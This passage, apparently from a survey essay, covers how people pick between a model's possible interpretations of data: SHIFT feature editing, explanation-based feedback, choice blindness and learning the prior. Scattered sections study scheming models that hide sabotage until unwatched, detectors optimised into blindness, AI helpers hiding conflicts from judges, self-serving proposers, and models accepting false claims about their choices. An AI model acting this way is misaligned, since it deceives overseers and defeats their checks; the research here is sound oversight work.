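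At any point inside Pythia, that activity is a list of 512 numbers, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person could name. A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on pairs of answers, rewrites the list x as a sum:

x = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + error

Each v is a fixed pattern of activity called a feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature for the current word. The constant b is the same for every word, and the error is what the sum leaves out. Training makes the error small but also penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. There are 64 times as many features as numbers in the list, which lets each feature specialise; one might respond only to female names, for example.

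Their technique, SHIFT, uses these features in four steps.

1. An algorithm estimates how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label would change if each feature were set to zero. Testing every feature separately would be slow, so the algorithm multiplies the feature's strength by the average rate at which the confidence changes with it. This left 67 features with a substantial effect.
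2. A person inspects each of the 67. The interface shows passages of general text that activate the feature most strongly, along with the words that become more or less likely when it is switched off. The person marks the feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task.
3. The system sets every irrelevant feature to zero. The researchers marked 55 of the 67 as irrelevant.
4. Optionally, the classifier trains again on the same ambiguous biographies.

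Many of the features were easy to interpret. Marks describes one that responded to "nurse" and "nursing" and another that responded to female names. A third feature had no clear pattern in the text that activated it, but it made words such as "himself", "beard" and "bald" more likely.

To see what the classifier had learned, the researchers tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels in this set about 50% of the time.

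| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on data in which gender didn't help predict the label.

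The person's judgements also did at least as well as a method that used the forbidden labels. When the researchers removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. SHIFT also needed the autoencoder. Marks and colleagues tried to apply the method to Pythia's individual neurons but gave up because almost none of them made sense. A simpler method, which lets the classifier see only how closely a text matches various named concepts, reached 83.3% profession accuracy.

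### Judging features instead of models

In SHIFT, a person judges one feature at a time rather than comparing two models, and the edited classifier is the result of 67 such decisions. Marks suggests using the same judgements to choose between two classifiers by picking the one with fewer suspicious features. He expects a second classifier to make the task easier, but the experiment had only one. Counting features could mislead, since one feature that determines most answers matters more than ten that barely affect them.

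Judging features avoids the mistake people seem to have made with the railway AI, when they asked what is relevant to danger instead of what the AI was using. In SHIFT, the algorithm has already identified the features the classifier uses, so the person only has to say which ones should matter. Most people can say whether a female name is relevant to being a nurse without knowing anything about neural networks.

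However, the judges in this experiment were the researchers, who had built the gender cue into the data. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted cues without knowing in advance what they are, and a judge who didn't know about the cue would be a better test of that. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, people rejected the faulty classifier only when they had been warned about possible cues. Crowd workers in Marks and colleagues' study rated the autoencoder's features as easier to interpret than neurons, but they didn't decide which features to remove.

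### Can a machine do the judging?

A large model could have thousands of features to inspect, so researchers have tried using a language model instead of a person to inspect them. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score how closely each feature related to gender or to a profession, and compared its scores with human labels on 60 examples. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

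That is moderate agreement, and it may be an overestimate, because the researchers had improved their instructions by studying the examples where the model and the human labels differed. The model usually erred by calling a related feature unrelated.

In a larger comparison, the machine judge had the opposite tendency. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features that control personality traits such as extraversion in a language model's writing. Out of 723 candidates, a language model accepted 286 and psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. The model accepted about three quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the model's choices. These figures give a kappa of about 0.31. Personality is harder to define than gender, so agreement on the cues in a classifier could be higher.

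Karvonen and colleagues also found that the choice of language model affects which cue a classifier learns, another example of underspecification. Classifiers built on Pythia relied mostly on gender, while those built on the larger Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. The Gemma classifiers' predictions matched profession for 86% of professors and nurses and matched gender for 64%, so the researchers had to treat profession as the unwanted cue when testing their autoencoders on Gemma. Even the number of biographies in each training step changed how much the classifiers relied on each cue.

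### Blocking a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which intervenes while a language model is being trained. Researchers identify patterns in the model's activity that represent unwanted concepts, and the system blocks these patterns throughout training, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. As in SHIFT, the training data stay the same, and the person's role is to recognise unwanted concepts.

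The method was first used on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, then on a case where the unwanted lesson is much broader. Language models trained to write insecure code can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Models trained with the method still learned to write insecure code but were up to ten times less misaligned than models trained in the ordinary way. The developer in effect chose between two interpretations of the same data, "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general".

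### Editing the inputs instead

*UNMASK*, the August 2026 system that searches for suspicious cues in text, does not inspect the classifier's internals. A language model proposes cues and writes each one as a short program that returns yes or no for any text. The system uses statistical tests to keep the cues that are associated with a particular label. A language model then rewrites some texts to remove cues the classifier appears to use, without changing the correct label, and the system measures how much the classifier's answer shifts.

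Its main test used classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK confirmed that a classifier based on the language model BERT relied on nine of ten cues in the training data, while one based on the related model RoBERTa relied on six. One of the strongest cues was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither classifier relied on it. Someone who read only a list of patterns in the data would have wrongly suspected both classifiers of using this cue.

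No person chooses anything in this process. People did check 100 of the rewritten texts, and the correct label had survived in 94.

Rewriting avoids Marks's problem without solving it. A rewritten text keeps its original label, so it can serve as the kind of labelled example that the problem excludes. For the biographies, a developer could swap the names and pronouns and see whether the classifier changed its answer. Rewriting is probably the better option when it is available, because it needs no autoencoder and the result is easy to understand.

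But a test that edits the scenario is not always available. UNMASK can only find cues that a short program can detect in the text, so it misses differences in topic or style. An edit can also change other things by accident. And a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is watching might still behave well in an edited scenario.

### Does SHIFT solve the problem as stated?

One objection is that SHIFT worked on something closer to the relaxed version, because the person had more help than the hard version allows. They read the features using general internet text, which includes plenty of female professors and male nurses. A feature's strongest examples in that text can therefore show whether it follows gender or profession.

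Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have been enough. Gender and profession always coincide in these biographies, but features respond to individual words. A feature that is active on "she" and inactive on "nursing" looks like a gender feature even if every woman in the data is a nurse. The biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but Marks considers that hypothesis far-fetched. He predicted this without reporting an experiment, though one would be easy to run. He accepts that such hypotheses could be a more serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour.

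A second difficulty is that people understand a feature by looking at what activates it and what it makes more likely, which is still studying inputs and outputs, on a smaller scale. Features need not be easier to understand than the model they come from. Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely at distinguishing a classifier that labels statements by whether they are true from one that labels them by whether intelligent people would believe them. Telling a feature for "true" from a feature for "believed by intelligent people" may be as hard as telling the classifiers apart.

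He suggests concentrating on problems where the unwanted features would stand out. If an AI is supposed to guard a diamond, a classifier that checks whether the diamond is still there should not depend on whether the camera shows it. Most people could recognise a feature about cameras as a warning sign. He also hopes that researchers will learn to interpret a feature by its connections to other features, so that they rely less on examples.

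The features can be incomplete. The autoencoders in *Sparse Feature Circuits* left between 1% and 15% of the variation in Pythia's activity unexplained, and that unexplained part could contain a cue. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, *feature absorption*. A feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features respond to those instead. A person who saw the S feature's strongest examples would name it correctly and switch it off, but part of the cue would remain.

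*SAEBench* made SHIFT one of eight standard tests and ran them on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Other methods beat the autoencoders on several of the tests. Sparse autoencoders may therefore not be the best source of features to judge, though this doesn't undermine the idea of judging features.

### Would anyone act on the evidence?

Even if the method works, people may not trust the result. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical tool that reads a model's internals and reports that a proposed action would be disastrous, and probably not by accident. Nobody can see why, even after an explanation. The essay argues that decision-makers would not withdraw a valuable model without seeing at least some bad behaviour that they could understand for themselves, even if the tool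 had excellent theoretical and experimental support.

The essay still describes several uses for internal evidence. It could lead investigators to an input on which the model does something clearly wrong, though a thorough enough search might make any model look bad. If a model has already sabotaged a piece of research, its internals could help show whether it did so deliberately. And employees who find the evidence convincing could take precautions that require little effort without persuading everyone else.

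Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that tests of behaviour are unlikely to show that a model is not scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. One clear act of sabotage could convince people that a model is dangerous, but a scheming model that waits for its chance could build up the same long record of good behaviour as a trustworthy one.

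The evidence that SHIFT removed the gender cue is itself behavioural, because it comes from the edited classifier doing well on the balanced biographies. A real instance of the hard problem would have no balanced set, so the evidence would consist of a list of features and a person's judgement of each.

Weaker evidence may be enough for choosing between models, though. Withdrawing a model is expensive, but a developer with two equally capable candidates loses little by preferring the one with fewer suspicious features. Repeating this kind of selection many times is riskier. According to a comment on Redwood's first essay, optimising against a detector may produce misalignment that the detector can no longer find. A developer who trained a hundred candidates and kept the one with the fewest suspicious features would be optimising against the detector to some extent, and might end up with the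 model whose unwanted features were hardest to recognise.

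## What does a person's own explanation add to a choice?

A developer who picks the model with the fewest suspicious features can only pick from the models on offer. In *explanation-based feedback*, a person says why an answer is right or wrong, or which features matter. The person can then rule out a whole class of interpretations at once, or name one that nobody proposed.

Suppose a system is learning which mushrooms a user likes. The user has accepted a green mushroom with a pleasant smell and rejected a brown one with a foul smell. Four rules fit these answers but differ on other mushrooms.

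| The user likes mushrooms that are | Green with a foul smell | Brown with a pleasant smell |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Accept | Reject |
| Pleasant-smelling | Reject | Accept |
| Both | Reject | Reject |
| Either | Accept | Accept |

If the rules are equally likely, finding the right one takes 2 bits of information, and grades on both of the new mushrooms would provide them. The remark "the colour does not matter" also identifies the right rule, because the other three use colour. Picking from the list would work just as well here, but lists get long quickly. With three yes/no features there are 256 possible rules, and only 16 of them ignore colour. The remark rules out the other 240 without anyone having to list them.

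A cautious system would treat the remark as evidence instead of using it to delete rules. If the user would say this 90% of the time when only smell matters and 10% of the time otherwise, the remark raises the probability of the smell rule from 25% to 75%.

An explanation can also supply an interpretation that the assistant didn't propose. If the calendar user who wanted unbroken time to write rejected all three readings of "keep my mornings free", the assistant would learn only that the right one was missing. If the user also said "I was in the middle of writing", the assistant could add a reading about protecting time to write.

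### Correcting a model's reasons

In *explanatory interactive learning*, a model shows its reasons and a person corrects them. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed CAIPI, a method that repeats four steps.

1. The classifier picks an unlabelled example, typically one it is unsure about, and predicts the label.
2. LIME shows which parts of the example mattered most to the prediction.
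3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.
4. The system makes copies of the example with the same label but with the marked parts changed, for instance at random. It adds these to the training data and trains the classifier again.

The copies are discriminating examples that the person has labelled without seeing. If the person marks colour as irrelevant on the green, pleasant-smelling mushroom, the system adds a brown one with the label "accept", which eliminates "green" and "both". The same correction on the rejected mushroom eliminates "either".

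Teso and Kersting tested the method on small pictures that could be classified by either of two rules. One rule required the four corners to have the same colour, and the other required three pixels in the top row to all have different colours. Every picture satisfied both rules or neither, so labels could not show which rule was intended, however many there were. A simulated user corrected each classifier's reasons according to one of the rules. A classifier designed to rely on few features moved towards whichever rule the corrections supported. The corrections had little effect on a classifier without that restriction, which kept learning both rules.

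In another test, each training picture of an item of clothing had a small corner patch whose shade revealed the label. In the test pictures, the shade was random. A network trained on labels alone was right 48% of the time. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The simulated user corrected all of the tens of thousands of training pictures and never made a mistake.

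Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, also used a version that adds a penalty to training instead of new examples. It minimises

label errors + λ₁ × Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

- A is 1 for each part of an image that the person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest.
- g measures how strongly the classifier's answer responds to a change in that part.
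- θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term keeps them small.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

Suppose two classifiers label every training mushroom correctly, and the user has marked colour as irrelevant. The first has a g of 2 for colour, so its penalty is 4λ₁ on each mushroom. The second ignores colour and has no penalty, so training favours it.

Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to a classifier for detecting disease in pieces of sugar beet leaf. Its accuracy on images that recorded many wavelengths of light was 99%, which seemed too high for a difficult task. Heat maps showed that it was identifying diseased leaves by the nutrient jelly underneath them. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers penalised any reliance on it during training.

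| Test images | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

Someone who only graded answers on the original images would have kept the worse classifier. However, the researchers' correction could not make the classifier completely ignore the background in ordinary colour photographs, which contain less information about the leaf.

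### Marking what matters

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, criticise such penalties for training a model to avoid the wrong reasons without teaching it the right ones. They add that the penalty can pull the weights against the labels, which slows or stalls training. They also say that if developers know about a misleading cue, removing it from the data is simpler.

In their own method, each explanation is a mask that shows only the part of the picture that justifies the label, such as a bird's beak. Training alternates between teaching the network to predict the labels and adjusting a single layer so that the features the network extracts from the whole picture resemble those it extracts from the masked one.

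Tao and Shokri then measured how much explanations reduce underspecification. They trained ten models on the same data and counted how often any two gave the same answer to a test picture. Two models guessing at random between two classes would agree about half the time.

| Training pictures | Labels only | Penalty on wrong reasons | Tao and Shokri's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 drawings of foxes and cats | 56% | 60% | 93% |
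| 500 drawings of foxes and cats | 78% | 71% | 94% |
| 50 triangles pointing up or down | 71% | 67% | 95% |
| 60 photographs of two bird species | 58% | 75% | 87% |

Agreement alone could mean that the models had all learned the same wrong rule. Tao and Shokri therefore planted a misleading cue in the training pictures, such as a square in the top left corner for foxes and the top right for cats. On test pictures without the squares, their models were the most accurate on all three datasets. They also tested the models on head shapes alone, triangles for foxes and circles for cats. After training on 50 pictures, their models were right 77% of the time, compared with 59% for models trained on labels. The advantage disappeared with 1,000 training pictures when nine in ten were of the same class.

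The researchers supplied the masks, so the results show what correct explanations can do, but not whether users would give them. Explanations also cost money to collect. Tao and Shokri cite prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for drawing a box. They found that explanations cut the number of pictures needed by a factor of at least three and sometimes ten. If every picture needs both a label and a box, explanations raise the total cost when the factor is three and cut it by more than half when the factor is ten.

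Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to agents that learn to play video games. In their method, EXPAND, a trainer watches a recording of the agent, grades its actions as good or bad, and marks the objects that matter, such as the car ahead. The system blurs everything else and adds a penalty equal to the average size of

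Q(original picture, action) − Q(blurred picture, action)

where Q is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. If blurring the scenery changes the estimate, the agent was relying on the scenery. The grades also apply to the blurred pictures.

When computer programs took the place of trainers, EXPAND needed 35% less experience and feedback on two simple games and about a third less on a driving game. In one room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than grades alone. Blurring whole pictures without using the marks did not help, so the benefit came from the explanations, not just from having more pictures.

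### Saying which features drove a preference

People can also explain a preference between two options. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, used mushrooms with six features, including colour, smell and texture. The user says which of two mushrooms is better, which has the better value of each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The system fits a reward function by minimising

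(1 − β) × errors about mushrooms + β × errors about single features

with β set to 0.5.

The system also uses what the user leaves out. If the user mentions only colour and smell, it assumes that the other four features did not affect this choice. It then swaps their values between the two mushrooms and keeps the preference the same. If the mushrooms differ in all four, one answer becomes 16 comparisons, one for each combination of swaps.

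With simulated users, this method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preferences to learn accurate reward functions. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, because the user's silence about the other five then ruled out the most possibilities.

However, people may not mention a feature because they haven't thought of it. Alice, whose flight-buying agent booked an overnight flight, would not have mentioned overnight travel when she explained her earlier choices. If one of the flights she compared was overnight, Peng and colleagues' method would change that detail and assume her preference stays the same. The system would then infer that she doesn't mind flying overnight, whereas an ordinary comparison would have left that uncertain.

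### When real people explain

Three studies tested parts of these methods with people, and two of them also looked at how much effort explaining takes.

Guan and colleagues gave human trainers up to 30 minutes to teach an agent the driving game. Trainers who only graded actions gave 2,405 grades on average, and those who also explained their grades gave 2,026. The agent learned significantly more from the explained grades, though each method had only three runs. The difference in the number of grades was small partly because the software highlighted the cars and lanes automatically. Trainers only had to deselect those that didn't matter, so they were in effect choosing from a machine-made list of reasons.

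Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people, 12 for each kind of question. Asking for a preference on every feature made the task slower and more frustrating than asking for simple comparisons. Oddly, asking for both those preferences and a description of what mattered did not. Groups of 12 were probably too small to measure effort well. The additional answers did produce better reward functions than comparisons alone, but the participants were applying reward functions that the researchers had given them, so nobody had to work out their own reasons.

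The largest study, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), measured how accurate people's corrections are. Its 713 participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked what an AI had used to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first of two experiments, their final boxes covered 76% of the face on average, with 88% on easy photographs and 62% on hard ones. When the AI's box was wrong, the average was 69%.

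Pesenti and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether seeing many mistakes early on would affect people's later corrections, and they found only small effects. The AI did not exist, so they could not measure how much the corrections would have improved it. Everyone also knew that the face was the right reason, whereas a person explaining why they prefer one answer to another does not know for certain what the right reason is.

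### Written reasons for language models

For language models, the natural explanation is a sentence or two about why one answer is better. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) added machine-written reasons to existing preferences. A model trained on preferences with these reasons produced preferred answers more often than one trained on ordinary preferences, even with a tenth as many examples. Such reasons can make training more efficient, but a machine's guess about why somebody made a choice adds no new evidence about that person.

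More recent work uses critiques written by people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model that writes its own critique before it picks the better answer. The model is rewarded for picking correctly and for writing a critique similar to the human one, which worked significantly better than rewarding correct picks alone. Human critiques are expensive, so a second model learns from a limited number of them to predict the similarity score for pairs that have none. This worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) likewise has human critiques for only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs.

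Even when a model is trained on people's reasons, its own reasons do not match theirs very closely. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) splits human explanations into separate points and counts how many appear in the model's explanation. Rewarding the model for both correct picks and matching reasons raised the share from 25% to 37%. The model still missed nearly two thirds of the points people made, though some of its other reasons may have been valid.

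The benefit may also be available without explanations. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people compared the behaviour of trained agents without knowing how the researchers had trained each one. Adding reasons to preferences raised the agents' scores from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. But agents trained on preferences and a regularisation term, a penalty that keeps the learned reward from fitting the data too freely, scored 68% and 82% without reasons. Agents trained with both reasons and the penalty scored 67% and 80%, so adding reasons to the penalty gained nothing.

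Task difficulty also matters. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that training on rationales helped considerably on some hard tasks, but on easier ones it helped less or even distracted the model.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users give faithful feedback. Psychologists have long doubted this, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reviews their doubts before testing the assumption on AI feedback. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choice by differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

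In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the faces and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, an effect called *choice blindness*. The effect was weaker in a 2012 study of moral and political opinions. People noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers, but some still argued for the opposite of what they had said.

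Wu repeated the experiment with the comparisons used in RLHF. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs of AI answers. After 10 of the 20 choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. In four of those 10 cases, it was actually the answer they had rejected. People noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, picking the one about the planet Venus. The participant then praised the other as "specific and accurate" for describing Lucifer as the brightest object after the moon and sun. Not every explanation was invented in this way. Some people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, without reporting a swap, and others wrote only vague praise.

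The set-up made the swaps hard to notice. Participants could no longer see both answers, had no personal stake in them, and had little reason to suspect a trick. They agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only 56% of the time, so many of the choices were probably close. People might notice more often if they were choosing between rules for their own calendar. The experiment shows that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason caused the choice, but it doesn't show that people's reasons are false when nobody has swapped anything.

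A false reason can do more damage than a mistaken choice, which misleads the system about only one pair. With Peng and colleagues' method, a false reason could create 15 more incorrect comparisons.

Replacing people with language models would not solve the problem. Wu told 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of those that objected seem to have relied on rereading their own reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 1.5% of the time when it had given reasons for its choice, but 52% of the time when it had given only the choice. The typical model also changed its choice 91% of the time when it was correctly told what it had chosen but urged to reconsider.

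Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose, which would prevent them from inventing reasons afterwards. However, the developers who used EvalGen changed their criteria once they saw more answers. Keeping both options on the screen while people explain would also help.

A system can also test an explanation by offering the user another choice. If the user says that colour does not matter, the system can offer two mushrooms that differ only in colour. If the user clearly prefers the green one, the explanation may be wrong, and the system can restore some probability to the rules that use colour.

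## Does choosing still work when the system knows more than the person?

A user can choose between two mushrooms because the answer depends only on the user's own preference. Many interpretations also depend on facts, and a system trained on billions of examples may draw on facts that no person has had time to learn. If it proposes three accounts of which patients a drug will help, the person choosing cannot read all the data behind them. A proposer with a stake in the outcome could take advantage of this.

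### Choosing an account of data that nobody can read

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to use people's judgement to decide between explanations of a very large data set. Ordinary training fits a neural network to past cases with known labels, then applies it to new cases. Many networks would fit the past cases, and which one training produces depends on technical details such as a preference for small weights. Christiano wants it to depend on what a thoughtful person would find plausible before seeing the data, which statisticians call a *prior*.

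If D were small, a person could study it and then forecast each case in D*. If D* were too large for that, people could forecast a random sample of its cases, and a network could learn to imitate their forecasts. The network would face only the kind of case it had trained on, so people would do all the generalising from old cases to new ones.

When D is too large to study, the system searches for a text z, perhaps a few pages long, that maximises

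log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

- z is a set of background statements, such as rules for extending trends and estimates of important quantities.
- P(z) is the probability a person gives to z before seeing the data.
- x is a case in D and y is its known label.
- P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who takes z for granted gives to the correct label.
- Σ adds up the results for all the cases in D.

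Nobody could answer that many questions, so networks learn to predict both judgements from a sample of people's answers. As the search changes z, people answer more questions about the current version. People then use the best text, z*, to label a random sample of D*, and a final network learns to imitate their labels.

In this scheme, the search selects z using human judgements of how plausible z is and what it implies about one case at a time, so the person never picks from a list.

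### The husky example

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, gave the scheme its other name and a simpler example. People have to label photographs of dogs but don't know the breeds. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some in D* stand on grass. One candidate for z describes a husky as any dog in a picture whose lower half is mostly white. Another describes it as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Both fit D, but people find the first absurd, so the second is chosen. They can then use it to recognise a husky on grass, although no labelled photograph showed one.

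The outcome depends on how well each account fits. Suppose people give the snow account a probability of one in a million and the wolf account one in a hundred. Snow is easy to see, so people using the snow account give each correct husky label a probability of 95%. Looking like a wolf is vaguer, so people using the wolf account give each one 90%. The table uses natural logarithms and assumes the two accounts do equally well on other breeds.

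| Huskies in D | Account | Log plausibility | Log fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Snow | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |
| 100 | Wolf | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| 1,000 | Snow | −13.8 | −51.3 | −65.1 |
| 1,000 | Wolf | −4.6 | −105.4 | −110.0 |

The wolf account has the higher total with 100 huskies, but the snow account overtakes it from 171 onwards. Plausibility counts only once, while the fit term grows with every example, so in a large data set a small advantage in fit can outweigh almost any human doubt. A third account could avoid this by describing the dog and adding that the huskies in this collection were all on snow. It would fit as well as the snow account and still let people recognise a husky on grass, but the search would have to find it.

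Barnes points out that describing a breed in words is probably much harder than showing examples. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron responds to dogs' ears". Labellers would run a photograph through the network and see which parts respond. But the notes could be wrong. Calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit D just as well, so the person judging plausibility has to catch the mistake. They should reject the notes if they see that snow alone, without ears or fur, sets off the "husky detector". The researchers did something similar with SHIFT when they judged a classifier's features one at a time.

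### Objections to learning the prior

Critics doubt that people can supply the prior, P(z). If z contains 1,000 independent statements and a person is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. Few people have reliable intuitions about probabilities this small. The usual reply is that the search needs only comparisons, so people only have to judge whether a change makes z more or less plausible. AI systems could also help them. If people concluded that the network's own prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it.

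Comparisons don't remove the difficulty if the statements depend on each other. Suppose a fair four-sided die decides whether three statements are true. The first is true on a 1 or 2, and the second on a 1 or 3. If the third is true on a 2 or 3, the three statements can never all be true. If the third is instead true on a 1 or 4, all three are true a quarter of the time. In both cases, each statement has a probability of one half and each pair a probability of one quarter. Someone who checks the statements one or two at a time cannot tell the cases apart.

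Irving, Shah and Hubinger examined this problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). They considered a z so large that people can only see statements that another model generates from it. Such a model can usually move between any two statements in tiny steps. For example, a sentence saying that huskies look like wolves might become one saying that huskies are related to wolves, and eventually one saying that ripe tomatoes are red. Because each statement is closely tied to its neighbours, even when the first and last are unrelated, z has no natural division into small independent groups that a person could judge separately. An AI helper could exploit this by citing many small, reassuring groups of statements while hiding a conflict among the rest. It is unclear whether an honest helper could always expose this with a short argument.

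A person would also need help to use such a large z. Christiano imagines z as a library of facts and rules of thumb, with two AI systems debating what it implies about a case and quoting short passages to the person. One commenter objected that the helpers might generalise badly from D to D*, which is the problem the scheme was meant to avoid. Christiano replied that developers should train the helpers on questions from both sets. But he became less optimistic about compressing z in this way, and came to expect that a competitive z would be about as large as the network's weights and look much like them. If so, choosing a readable account becomes the problem of understanding a network's internals.

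Another worry is that an explanation may have nothing to do with how a system reaches its answers. A system rewarded only for correct forecasts and sensible-sounding explanations could produce the two separately. Learning the prior connects them, because the explanation z scores well only if people who use it predict the labels correctly, and the final network imitates those people.

The final network could still fail in rare cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined a network that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions. If it gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N), it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only that answers are good on average. But he argued that without it, people couldn't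 tell whether an answer was good, so they couldn't look for the rare bad ones.

Neither Christiano nor Barnes reports an experiment, and Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Nobody appears to have tested the whole scheme since. Inverse Constitutional AI, described earlier, has no plausibility term, but it tests something like the second half of the formula because it keeps written principles that help a language model predict known choices.

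### A tailored account can beat the truth

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies what happens when whoever proposes an interpretation cares which one is chosen. This can matter even if an AI proposer has nothing like a human motive. A scheduling assistant rewarded in training for the number of meetings it booked could learn to propose interpretations of the user's past behaviour that justify more meetings.

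In their theory, everybody sees the same data h. A persuader offers a *model*, meaning an account of how likely those data would be in each possible state of the world. The receiver compares it with their own account, called the *default*, and adopts whichever has the higher

fit = Σ μ(ω) × π(h | ω)

Here ω is a possible state of the world, μ(ω) is the probability the receiver gave that state beforehand, and π(h | ω) is the probability of the data h in that state, according to the account.

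Suppose a coin lands tails, tails, heads, heads, heads. The receiver doesn't know the coin's chance of heads and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of a particular sequence with a heads and b tails is then a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2).

| Account | Fit | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| The same coin every time (true) | 3! 2!/6! = 1/60, or 1.7% | 4/7, or 57% |
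| Somebody swapped the coin after the second toss | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3% | 4/5, or 80% |

The false account fits five times better, so the receiver adopts it and becomes much too optimistic. The comparison is unfair because the persuader picked the moment of the swap after seeing the tosses. Somebody who gave equal weight to all four possible moments would find that "swapped at some point" has a fit of 3.8%, only 2.3 times that of the truth. If such swaps happen one time in 20, the probability that one happened here is still only about 11%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers don't make this correction, invent their own accounts, or discount accounts from an interested party. They argue that relaxing some of these assumptions leaves the main results broadly intact.

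A false interpretation can most easily seem more convincing than the true one when the data are noisy, because a true account of noise cannot make any particular sequence very likely. More data can make this worse by giving the persuader more patterns to pick from. More data helps only if receivers would accept just one interpretation of it.

There is a limit to what a persuader can achieve. The better an account fits, the less it can change the receiver's beliefs, since unsurprising data teach little. The highest probability a persuader can get the receiver to give any state is

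prior probability of the state / fit of the default

Suppose an investor thinks 20% of funds are good, and under the investor's default interpretation, a fund's high past returns had a 35% probability. A broker can raise the investor's belief that this fund is good to at most 57%. The broker couldn't persuade the investor that high returns prove a fund is good, because then only good funds could have high returns, and the probability of seeing them would be at most 20%, lower than under the default.

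### How people choose between accounts in experiments

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with advisers and investors. Both saw whether a made-up company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years and knew that it had changed its chief executive once. The adviser then told the investor when the change had happened and how likely success was before and after it. The investor cared only about the chance of success under the new chief executive. Some advisers earned more if the investor was optimistic, others if the investor was pessimistic, and others if the investor was accurate.

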